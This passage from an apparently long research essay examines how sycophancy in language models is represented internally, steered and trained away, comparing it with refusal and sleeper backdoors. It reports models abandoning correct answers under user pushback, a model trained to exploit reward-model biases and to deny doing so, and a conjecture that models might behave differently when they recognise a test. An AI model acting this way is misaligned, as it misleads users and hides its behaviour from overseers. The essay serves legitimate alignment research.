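| Probe direction, feed-forward part | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Probing the residual stream worked very well, but steering there gave almost no control. It left Gemma's flip rate unchanged and lowered Llama's about as much as a random direction did. Only steering the attention heads did better, though the Gemma result is weak. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. On a set that size, Gemma would have flipped 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference chance could easily produce. Llama's drop, from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, is much too large to put down to chance,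 so the evidence that a few heads can control the behaviour comes mainly from Llama.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tests whether the same direction works for sycophancy about facts and about opinions. The assistant first corrects a user's false claim in the factual conversations, and declines to take the user's side in the opinion conversations. The user then pushes back, and the model either gives in or holds its position. The researchers built a probe and a steering vector from each kind of conversation and tested both on the other kind. The steering rows in the table give the range over which steering could move the share of sycophantic replies.

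| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC, same kind of conversation | 0.93–0.98 | 0.91–0.92 |
| Probe AUROC, other kind | 0.87–0.91 | 0.61–0.70 |
| Steering range, vector from the same kind | 63–82 points | 22 points (facts), 59 (opinions) |
| Steering range, vector from the other kind | 63–82 points | 11 points (facts), 19 (opinions) |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

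In Gemma, giving in about a fact and giving in about an opinion look like one behaviour, while in Llama they look more like two. The separation in Llama is incomplete. A probe trained on a mixture of both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 0.92 on each, so a single direction can detect both if researchers build it from both. A mixed steering vector also worked fairly well, lowering Llama's sycophancy to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. Using two separate vectors together lowered it to 9% and 7%.

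Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found no direction that predicted capitulation well enough to use. They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, challenged each answer in four scripted ways, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its second reply. The flip rates were 41.8% and 43.1%, so there were plenty of flips to detect. On held-out questions, the best direction had an AUROC of 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama. The researchers had set 0.70 in advance as the minimum for a usable direction and planned to ablate only a direction that met it. Neither did, so they ran no causal test.

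### Why the searches disagree

The most important difference is probably when in the conversation the researchers read the activations. Baez and colleagues read them at the very end, after the model had given in or held firm. Genadi and colleagues also appear to have used conversations that include the second answer. By then the text contains phrases such as "My apologies", so a probe can do well by detecting what the model has just written. The high accuracy of Genadi and colleagues' probes in the early layers fits this explanation. Such a probe detects sycophancy only after it has happened, but readability requires predicting it. Aamir and Bin Adil set a harder task because they read the activations before their models had begun the reply.

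In a larger model, sycophancy may be predictable before the reply. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, presented Llama 3 8B with opinions and factual claims and asked whether it agreed. Activations at the last token before the answer predicted agreement on new topics with an AUROC of 0.81. But some of the claims were plainly false, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model rejected nearly all of those. A probe could therefore score well by detecting falsehoods rather than deference to the user. Aamir and Bin Adil largely removed this shortcut by comparing cases where the model changed its answer with cases where it kept its answer to the same question.

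They also showed how easily a weak test can produce a direction that isn't there. In a pilot with 26 flips and 26 held answers, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples from which they had built it, but only 0.53 on held-out questions. An activation in Qwen has 1,536 entries, and with so few examples the two class means will differ somewhere by accident. Suppose the activations were pure noise, spread evenly over d independent dimensions, with n examples in each class. The accidental gap between the means would be about √(2d/n) standard deviations. By the bell-curve formula from the discussion of the sleeper probe, a probe scored on its own examples would then have

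AUROC ≈ Φ(√(d/n))

At the layer that Aamir and Bin Adil selected, this in-sample AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.62 as they added data. With n = 26, the formula gives 0.79 if d is 17. The final sample had 143 flips and 212 held answers, equivalent to about 171 in each class, and the formula gives 0.62 for the same d. Real activations have many more than 17 dimensions but vary mostly along a few of them, so noise alone could account for nearly all of the apparent signal. The same procedure detected whether a prompt contained any pushback with an AUROC of 1.000, so it could find a strong signal where one existed.

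Overfitting of this kind is not a good explanation for the positive results, because Genadi et al. and Baez et al. both scored their probes on examples not used in training. Model size may matter more. The null result comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the positive results from models with 3 to 12 billion, but none of these studies varied size on a fixed task.

### Steering without a bottleneck

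Models mostly stop refusing when one direction is removed. The evidence that sycophancy depends on any direction in this way is much weaker. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used system prompts to give Gemma 2 three styles of sycophancy: warm accommodation, flattery and conflict avoidance. They added the eight main directions for each style to the activations of a neutral model. This reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for flattery, 86% for warm accommodation and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the directions from a sycophantic model affected its next token less than 7% as much as wiping out the whole layer did.

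Taken at face value, this result means that those directions can produce sycophancy but aren't necessary for it. The comparison with refusal is not quite fair, though, because Jain and colleagues removed the directions at one layer and one token, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated theirs at every layer and token. A full ablation of the sycophancy directions might have had a larger effect.

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, also used several directions at once. They had a model rewrite answers in steps from openly disagreeable to extremely sycophantic, and kept only the sparse-autoencoder features whose activity rose at every step. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with these features reduced its sycophancy more than the other steering methods they tried. Sycophancy can therefore be steered in several models, usually through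 a set of directions or heads, though the size of the effect varies a good deal. The evidence that a probe can detect sycophancy before the model replies is still weak.

### How far training has reduced it

In 2023, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models to be less sycophantic, using synthetic examples built from simple templates and only facts the models already got right. According to a summary reproduced by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the training also reduced sycophancy on prompts that did not follow the templates.

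The same summary describes a 2025 study by Irpan and colleagues, who trained Gemma 2 2B to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. Its rate of avoiding sycophancy rose from 49% to about 62%. Copying activations into the model from the unpressured version of each prompt raised its resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. If the two measures are comparable, changing the model's activations could do much more than training did. But the copied activations differed for each prompt, so this doesn't show that one fixed change to the weights would work as well.

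Chen and colleagues' own study, from August 2026, tested far more methods. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways of training Qwen3.5 2B, tried each for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and refined them according to the scores. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. Three benchmarks measured sycophancy, covering answers to factual questions, feedback on users' work, and advice to users who describe a personal conflict. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

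share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three shares, so a method that fails on one benchmark cannot make up for it on the others. The table lists the best result from each of four searches, which differed in what the agents could use.

| What the agents could use | Feedback | Personal conflicts | Overall |
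|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data | 41.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 37.0% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| The same plus self-distillation | 61.9% | 12.9% | 18.7% |
| Any method | 67.7% | 33.3% | 26.4% |

The overall figure implies that even the best method closed only about 8% of the gap on factual answers (0.264³/(0.677 × 0.333) ≈ 0.08), the benchmark of the three that is closest to the Canberra example. Plain fine-tuning made the model's feedback much more honest but hardly changed its advice about people's conflicts.

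In self-distillation, a model learns to match the probabilities that a version of itself gives under better conditions, such as without pressure from the user. The best unrestricted method created those conditions by steering a copy of the model away from a sycophancy direction, then trained the ordinary model to imitate the copy. A direction can therefore help training even when it doesn't help predict the effects of training. How much the direction helped here is uncertain, because each row of the table comes from a single search and the unrestricted agents could also use other techniques.

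Some of the improvement carried over to prompts not used in training. The top-scoring method beat the original model on a benchmark of false premises and repeated pushback that the agents had never seen. But another search, which accepted only methods that a judge considered surprising, scored higher on the three main benchmarks and barely better than the original model in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. The headline figure of 26.4% is also somewhat inflated because it is the best of about 150 attempts.

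The training sets were small, with a median of about 450 examples. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, 100 harmful examples removed nearly all refusals. The measures and models differ, but the contrast is large enough to count against treating sycophancy as being as easy to remove as refusal.

Results for larger models are harder to interpret. In a search on GLM-4 32B that targeted ten failures at once, the best acceptable method closed 16.7% of the gap on sycophancy and delusion. Another method closed 64.5%, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. They also trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. This brought its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is the closest these results come to a developer's own measurement,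 but the score combines ten failures, so it does not show how much sycophancy fell.

### Using the location to guide training

If sycophancy is located in specific parts of a model, training only those parts might help reduce it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tests this in SmolLM, a small open model, using a causal method to select the attention heads that carry sycophancy. The sycophantic fraction was 0.43 with the selected heads switched off, against 0.59 with 32 random heads switched off, so the selected heads had a particular influence on the behaviour.

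Training only those heads lowered sycophancy from 24% to 3% on one test. On a second test it fell from 27% to 19%, which could be chance (p = 0.10). The first result is the largest reduction among these training studies, but it may not carry over to other kinds of question. Testing whether the location mattered would also require training random heads in the same way. When Wang and Veitch made that comparison for truthfulness, the random heads often did just as well.

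Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a direction to stop sycophancy from developing. Their models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, became sycophantic during DPO because of the overall pattern of the preference data, not any single example. Changing only the data or only the usual training objective failed to prevent this. It worked better to penalise how far the model's preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction.

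The simplest case has a preference that is a weighted sum w·z of the activation z. Its dependence on a direction v is then w·v, and training minimizes

loss = preference loss + λ(w·v)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With w = (1, 2) and v = (0, 1), the dependence is 2 and the penalty is 4λ. Changing w to (1, 0) brings the penalty to zero without changing the activation at all. The model can still represent that an answer agrees with the user but no longer prefers the answer for that reason.

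This reduced sycophancy without changing the preference data. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept afterwards, much as probes could still detect harmful requests in models that had stopped refusing them. A direction helped prevent the behaviour, but being able to read the concept afterwards did not mean that prevention had failed.

### Sycophancy beside refusal and the sleeper models

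Four features of a behaviour seem likely to affect how well training removes it. None of them concerns how compactly the model represents it.

| Feature | Refusal of harmful requests | Sleeper backdoor | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it appear on ordinary prompts that training can include? | Yes, anyone can write a harmful request | Only if the trainer has the trigger | Yes, and often |
| Does it depend on cues that training may miss? | Slightly | Almost entirely | In part |
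| How did it arise? | Developers taught it on purpose | Researchers inserted it | Mostly as a by-product of preference training |
| Does later training still reward it? | Safety training does, but harmful fine-tuning works against it | Usually neither rewards nor penalizes it | Preference training may |

Sycophancy shares the first feature with refusal. It most resembles a backdoor in the second feature, and it differs from both test cases in the last.

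### Where it resembles refusal

The models that Aamir and Bin Adil tested gave up more than 40% of their correct answers after a single sentence of pushback, so a trainer doesn't have to search for the behaviour. The trainer can ask a question with a known answer, object to the model's answer, and train the model to keep it if it was right. This training has frequent errors to correct, which the sleeper models' safety training mostly lacked.

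Both behaviours also emerge during the later stages of training. The best explanation for the fragility of refusal was that safety training adds only a small connection to distinctions the model already makes. Similarly, a model may already represent both the right answer and the user's disagreement, and preference training may only have taught it to give the disagreement too much weight. If so, a modest amount of training should reduce that weight. Sycophancy is also a fair test for someone who restricts the inference to behaviours that come from ordinary training.

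The resemblance is limited because removing sycophancy is more complicated than removing refusal. A model that complies with everything no longer refuses, but a model that stops being sycophantic by never changing its mind also loses the ability to accept a correction. In Genadi and colleagues' breakdown for Gemma, 21% of all answers went from correct to incorrect after a challenge, and 11% went from incorrect to correct. Training has to stop the first kind of change while preserving the second.

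A direction may not separate empty agreement from well-founded agreement. Buchan steered Llama 3 8B towards disagreement, using the difference between its mean activations when it agreed and when it disagreed. On topics where the model had agreed with both of two opposite opinions, agreement fell by 89%. It also fell by 14% on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. The direction seems to control agreement in general, though it affects empty agreement much more. The two kinds of agreement did occupy largely different directions in the model's activations, so training could in principle learn to separate them, provided the examples included users who were right as well as users who were wrong.

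### Where part of it may behave like a backdoor

Users can push back in many ways, and it is hard to guess which will sway a particular model. Aamir and Bin Adil tested four challenges, including simple doubt and an emotional appeal in which the user is upset by the answer. Qwen flipped on 49.7% of correct answers after simple doubt and 37.7% after the emotional appeal. Llama showed the opposite pattern, flipping on 37.8% after simple doubt and 52.4% after the emotional appeal. A developer who wrote corrective examples for Qwen's main weakness could leave Llama's mostly uncovered.

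The same concern applies to facts and opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the factual probe had an AUROC of only 0.61 on opinion conversations. If training is as specific as the probes, teaching that model to defend facts may do little to stop it from adopting the user's opinions. Under plain fine-tuning, feedback improved but results on the personal-conflict benchmark barely changed, which shows that corrections can stay narrow.

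Cues about who is asking could be even harder to cover in training. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on sycophantic data made three of four models significantly better at recognizing that they were being tested, while adding little other misalignment. The paper suggests that some apparent misalignment in tests may come from sycophancy towards the researchers. By extension, though this is conjecture, a model might resist users when it recognizes a sycophancy test and give in to them otherwise. Safety training that resembled a test would then miss the sycophancy outside tests, as untargeted training misses a backdoor.

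Training can stop a model from admitting to sycophancy without stopping the sycophancy itself. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of sycophancy, training Llama 3.3 70B to please the reward model, the second model that scores answers during RLHF. They gave it documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations, and then used DPO to reward it for exploiting most of them. They then trained it to deny doing this. Its admissions fell almost to zero, but it went on exploiting the biases at about the same rate. One sparse-autoencoder feature was active across many of these exploits, so the behaviour was at least partly readable. The researchers did not report trying to train the behaviour away.

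The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt that cue-dependent sycophancy is as well hidden as a real backdoor. The model exploited five biases that DPO had never rewarded, so what it learned extended beyond the cues in its training, and a correction might too. In Aamir and Bin Adil's two models, the directions marking the presence of the four kinds of pushback were also fairly similar, with cosines of 0.64 to 0.88, though the prompts' shared length and format explain much of this. Training on one kind of pushback will probably have some effect on the others, which we can't assume for an arbitrary trigger phrase.

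### When later training brings it back

Sleeper backdoors can persist because nothing in later training counteracts them. Later training may even reinforce sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues note that biases in reward models contribute to sycophancy towards users, and the DPO experiments by Fel and colleagues show that models can learn it from preference data even when no individual example looks wrong.

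Suppose corrective training cuts a model's flip rate by four-fifths, from 50% to 10%, and the next round of preference training moves it 30% of the way back to 50%, leaving it at 22%. Repeating both rounds brings it to 4.4% and then to 18.1%, and further repetition makes little difference. Testing the model right after each correction would suggest that sycophancy was easy to remove, but users would get a model that still flips on more than one in six correct answers.

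Sycophancy in this example is not shallow under the definition used for backdoors and refusal, because it returns. But its return has nothing to do with how deeply the weights store it, and the remedy would be to change the preference training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so it is unknown how closely real models match this pattern.

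### What a sycophancy direction allows one to conclude

If a probe works on finished replies, developers have a reason to use it for monitoring, but they can't infer anything about training from that alone. If a probe predicts flips before the reply, on questions that weren't used to build it, the model has already computed something related to whether it will give in. Sycophancy would then be readable in the full sense, but the backdoors that survived safety training were also readable in that sense.

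As with refusal, successful steering makes it more likely that training on suitable examples can reduce sycophancy. It may also provide a training tool, like the steered teacher and the DPO penalty. It doesn't show which examples are suitable, whether the improvement will extend to other kinds of pressure, or whether the next round of preference training will undo it.

Failing to find a direction is also weak evidence. Aamir and Bin Adil looked at only one token position in the residual stream of two very small models, so sycophancy in those models could still depend on attention heads or on several directions together. Their result gives no reason to expect the models to resist corrective training.

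Directions might still predict how far a correction spreads, and the contrast that Baez and colleagues found could be used to test this. One could train Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B to resist giving in on factual questions only, until both had improved equally, then measure how often they give in on opinions. If directions do predict the spread, the improvement should carry over well in Gemma, where the steering vectors for facts and opinions have a cosine of 0.84, and poorly in Llama, where it is −0.11. Putting both models through the same round of preference training and then retesting them would show whether either improvement lasts.
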